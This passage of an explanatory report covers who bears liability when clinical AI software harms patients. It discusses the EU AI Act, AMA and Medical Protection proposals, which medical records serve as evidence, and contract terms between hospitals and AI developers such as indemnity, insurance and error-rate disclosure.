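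The EU's AI Act regulates safety but does not itself compensate patients. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside safety assessment. Makers of these devices will have to document how the software works, state its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but a patient injured in 2026 cannot yet rely on those duties. As adopted, the Act gave makers until August 2027 to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that deadline to August 2028 at the latest.

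### Who would gain from the proposed reforms

Many physicians think the current rules make them fully liable. Mansi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 19 American physicians about a tool that recommends drugs and doses in *It's still 100% on me* (2026). Uncertainty about liability would lead these physicians to avoid the tool's recommendations. In the AMA's survey, clear liability rules ranked first among the regulatory actions that would build physicians' trust.

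On 13 October 2026 the AMA published a governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Under it, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Later that month the AMA proposed a liability framework that divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also criticised contracts that make customers cover a vendor's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when so much of its development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

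In November the AMA went further and adopted a policy of seeking new laws. Bettelheim reports that these would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product would be liable for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the laws would also protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation.

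Physicians gain most from this policy. Protecting those who reject AI advice is well justified, because the mock-jury studies suggest that they now face a penalty for disagreeing. Protecting those who follow the advice is reasonable when they had no way to detect the error. But if a law protected physicians unconditionally, whether they followed the AI or rejected it, the man might have no claim against a physician who never opened the letter. Protection should depend on whether the physician took reasonable care. Compulsory insurance is the part of the policy that most clearly helps patients, since a claim against a company without money is worthless.

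In Britain, Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that defends doctors and dentists, called in June 2026 for the law to close the gap in product liability. Phillips reports that it fears doctors will become a "liability sink", open to a claim whether they reject good advice or follow bad advice. The reform would benefit its members, but also patients, who would gain a claim they now lack. Phillips, who works for a firm of patent attorneys, defends negligence as the more flexible rule. A court can use it to hold a hospital liable for careless deployment, a manufacturer liable for false claims about accuracy, or both, depending on the facts. She accepts that this flexibility makes results hard to predict and that patients may struggle to pursue a foreign or insolvent vendor.

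Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a "black box". That would save hospitals work, but it fits the man's case badly because only the hospital knew that it had replaced the scanner. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This would save its members money, and light monitoring is reasonable for low-risk products. But monitoring is how anyone would discover that software for reading head scans misses small bleeds. If each group got what it asked for, physicians would be protected, hospitals would leave the monitoring to vendors, and vendors would do less of it.

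### Records as evidence

The records that help a hospital learn from disagreements also serve as evidence. Mansi and colleagues note that the usual evidence in American malpractice cases is medical records, professional guidelines and expert testimony.

| Record | Why it matters in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| The physician's own reading, with the time, before the AI's answer appeared | It proves an independent first reading, which made mock jurors less likely to find a breach. |
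| The fact about the patient that justified departing from the AI or the guideline | Courts expect a reason, and one written afterwards is less convincing. |
| The risks the physician explained and what the patient chose | It answers a claim that the patient did not know about a significant risk. |
| The AI's output, its version and the data it received | Without them, nobody can show whether the software, the data or the physician was at fault. |
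| The hospital's tests of the software, including error rates for different kinds of patient | They show whether reliance was reasonable, and error rates can change how jurors see a disagreement. |

The physician can make the first three entries in a minute or two, and the hospital is responsible for the other two. A stored AI warning can help the patient win, but Berz argues that under English law a hospital would be wrong to keep less for that reason. Courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled, so a gap in the record could hurt the hospital more than the warning would.

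Berz thinks the physician may also have a duty to disclose the extra risk of misdiagnosis if the hospital's tests show that the software performs worse in a group to which the patient belongs. If nobody has tested the software in that group, there may be no such duty. The law may therefore require less disclosure than good practice does for someone like the 77-year-old woman, whose estimate is based on few similar patients.

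### What to put in the contract

A contract between a hospital and a developer does not normally take away the patient's right to sue, but it can change who pays in the end. The most important term is the indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards the man $2 million and holds the developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the physician, whom the hospital employs, 20%. Without an indemnity, the hospital pays $1 million for itself and the physician, and the developer pays the rest. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer, it pays the whole $2 million, including the half that resulted from the developer's silence. A hospital should refuse that term and ask the developer to cover losses caused by the developer's own software or concealment.

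An indemnity is no use if the developer cannot pay, so the contract should require the developer to carry insurance and prove it every year. The insurance protects the hospital as well as the patient, because in some places a patient can collect the full award from any party at fault. If the hospital pays the full award, it must then try to recover the developer's share.

The contract should require the developer to disclose error rates by type of patient and finding, and to report new faults within a fixed number of days. Under this term, the hospital would have had the error rate for small bleeds before the man arrived. If the developer had withheld it, the hospital could have sued for breach of contract without proving a defect. The contract should also require the developer to keep logs and earlier versions of the software and hand them over after an injury, because without them the hospital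 may have to defend a decision that nobody can reconstruct.

The contract should also specify who retests the software after a new scanner or an update, and bar clinical use until the retest is complete.

Physicians who work as independent contractors should ask to see these terms, because an employer's indemnity may not cover them. They should look especially for a clause like the one in the Alabama case, which leaves all final decisions to the physician. A hospital may have to accept some version of this clause, since physicians do make the final decision with most such systems. But it can add that the clause does not excuse the developer from liability for defects, misleading performance figures or failures to warn. The hospital should also check that its rota gives physicians time to read the scans themselves, because otherwise the clause is false.
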